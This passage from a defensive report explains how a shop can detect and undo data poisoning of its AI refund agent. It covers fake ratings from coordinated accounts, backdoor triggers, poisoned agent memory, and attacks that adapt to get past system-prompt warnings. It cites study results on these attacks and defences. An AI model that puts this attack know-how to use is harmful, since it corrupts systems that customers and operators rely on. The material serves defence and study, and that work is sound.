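| 50 accounts, cap of two | 100 | 9,000 | 1.1% |
| 500 accounts, cap of two | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 50 accounts, cap of two, honest customers who gave ten ratings each | 100 | 1,800 | 5.3% |

The resellers can get around the cap by opening 500 accounts and giving two ratings from each, but this makes their attack more expensive, especially if the shop accepts ratings only from accounts with a completed purchase. If each account then costs them $10, they have to spend $5,000 instead of $500. The last row shows that a cap works less well where honest users rate often, because it discards most of their ratings too.

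A share of 1% may also be less safe than it sounds. In the experiment with false financial news, 100 malicious examples had a clear effect, and the cap still allows the resellers 100 ratings. The shop should therefore also check how many ratings each subject receives. If late refunds normally receive 40 ratings a week, another 100 would stand out, although they would barely change the weekly total.

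### Looking for coordinated raters

To find the 500 accounts, the shop can look for groups that behave too much alike. Suppose 30 accounts registered within the same hour and each gave five stars to a late refund. If 80% of honest customers would do the same, the chance that 30 unconnected customers would all do so is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Such agreement is good evidence against a group the shop already suspected. But if the shop scans 1,000 groups of this size, it should expect about one to look this suspicious by chance.

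Resellers can avoid the test by spreading their registrations over several weeks and giving ordinary ratings to other chats. Honest people can also fail it, for instance when a consumer forum encourages its members to complain about the new returns policy. Instead of deleting suspicious ratings, the shop would do better to keep them out of training until someone has looked at them.

Trusted comparison data can reveal an attack even if the shop can't identify the accounts behind it. The shop could ask 200 customers with long purchase histories to rate a random sample of the same answers. If half of them give a refusal one star, compared with 80% of the public ratings, the 30-point gap is more than eight times the panel's standard error of about 3.5 points. The panel would need to resemble the shop's other customers, since loyal customers may be more patient. It would miss a small attack, because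 malicious raters who supply 1% of the ratings can shift the one-star share by at most one percentage point.

### Probes on every new version

Besides testing each new version with simulated customers, the shop can ask it fixed questions, called probes, and compare the answers with those from the last trusted version. Multiple-choice probes may give an earlier warning than open questions. In the study by Hillel and colleagues, multiple-choice probes revealed a false claim that the model did not yet repeat in its own words.

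Probes have to cover the subjects someone would want to influence, such as refunds, discounts and recommended brands. They are of little use against backdoors, because the poisoned models in the fine-tuning experiments behaved normally on ordinary requests, and mostly even after phrases resembling the trigger. A company that doesn't know the trigger is more likely to find the attack by searching the training data, for example for an odd phrase that recurs in documents from unrelated sources.

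Releasing each version to a few customers first limits the harm from visible faults. It does less against a backdoor, which stays inactive until the attacker uses it, or against a false claim that comes up only once in several thousand chats.

### Checking what goes into memory

Companies can check an entry in an agent's memory when the agent saves it, retrieves it, or is about to act on it (*The Price of Safety*, 2026). *MemPoison* (2026) tested several kinds of defence and found that none covered every stage. Checks on saving mainly stopped openly harmful entries and were less effective against entries that become harmful only in combination with others or after a trigger.

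Instructions to the model are also an unreliable defence. Pulipaka and colleagues used an optimised warning in the system prompt to cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences and beliefs from 95% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to the warning. The same warning kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at zero, so a company has to test such a defence on the model it uses.

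Judging a memory entry by its wording can lead a filter to reject harmless entries or accept malicious ones. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a model help score how trustworthy each entry was. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 with a perfect score, and 54 of those 82 were malicious. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confidently worded falsehood earns high trust under this approach. Its own method also scores an entry's provenance, the record of where it came from, and uses the lower of the two scores, so a note from an unknown web page stays untrusted however convincing it sounds.

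### Tracing and undoing a contaminated update

Suppose the shop retrains its agent every night and discovers on 20 June that the resellers began rating on 3 June. All 17 versions since then have learned from the malicious ratings, so the shop has to go back to the version from 2 June, remove those ratings from its data, and retrain on what remains. If it leaves the ratings in the data, the next night's training will bring the fault back. The shop also has to roll back anything else it built from the ratings, such as a reward model, and retrain it without them.

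Memory has to be cleaned up separately. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to repair a memory containing 30 planted entries. The score measured how well each method removed bad entries, kept good ones and stopped the bad ones from returning; doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64 out of 1. No automatic method that spared the rest of the memory could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source, so a person has to review such entries. Deletion can also miss copies. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites research showing that incomplete deletion leaves some of the content behind. This could happen if the refund agent had already summarised a false note in another entry.

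The company can do all this only if it already has the necessary records. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a survey of memory security that concluded that defences must start with recording provenance and versions at the time of storage. The same applies to training data.

| Record | What it allows the company to do |
|---|---|
| Account or source, and time, for every rating, example and document | Find everything else from the same source |
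| A copy of each document as the company collected it | Examine text that the publisher has since changed |
| List of the data used to train each version | Identify the first contaminated version |
| Saved weights and settings of earlier versions | Restore a clean version and retrain from it |
| Author, source and change history of each memory entry | Isolate one writer's entries and whatever the agent derived from them |
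| Version and memory entries used in each run | Find the customers whom the fault affected |

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) shows that the memory records can be simple. It attaches four fields to each entry: the agent that created it, the channel it came through, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and a history of changes. For ratings, the shop needs only a consistent code for each account, not the customer's name. If the shop had removed all account information to protect privacy, it could still restore the version from 2 June, but it would have to discard every rating since then, including the honest ones.
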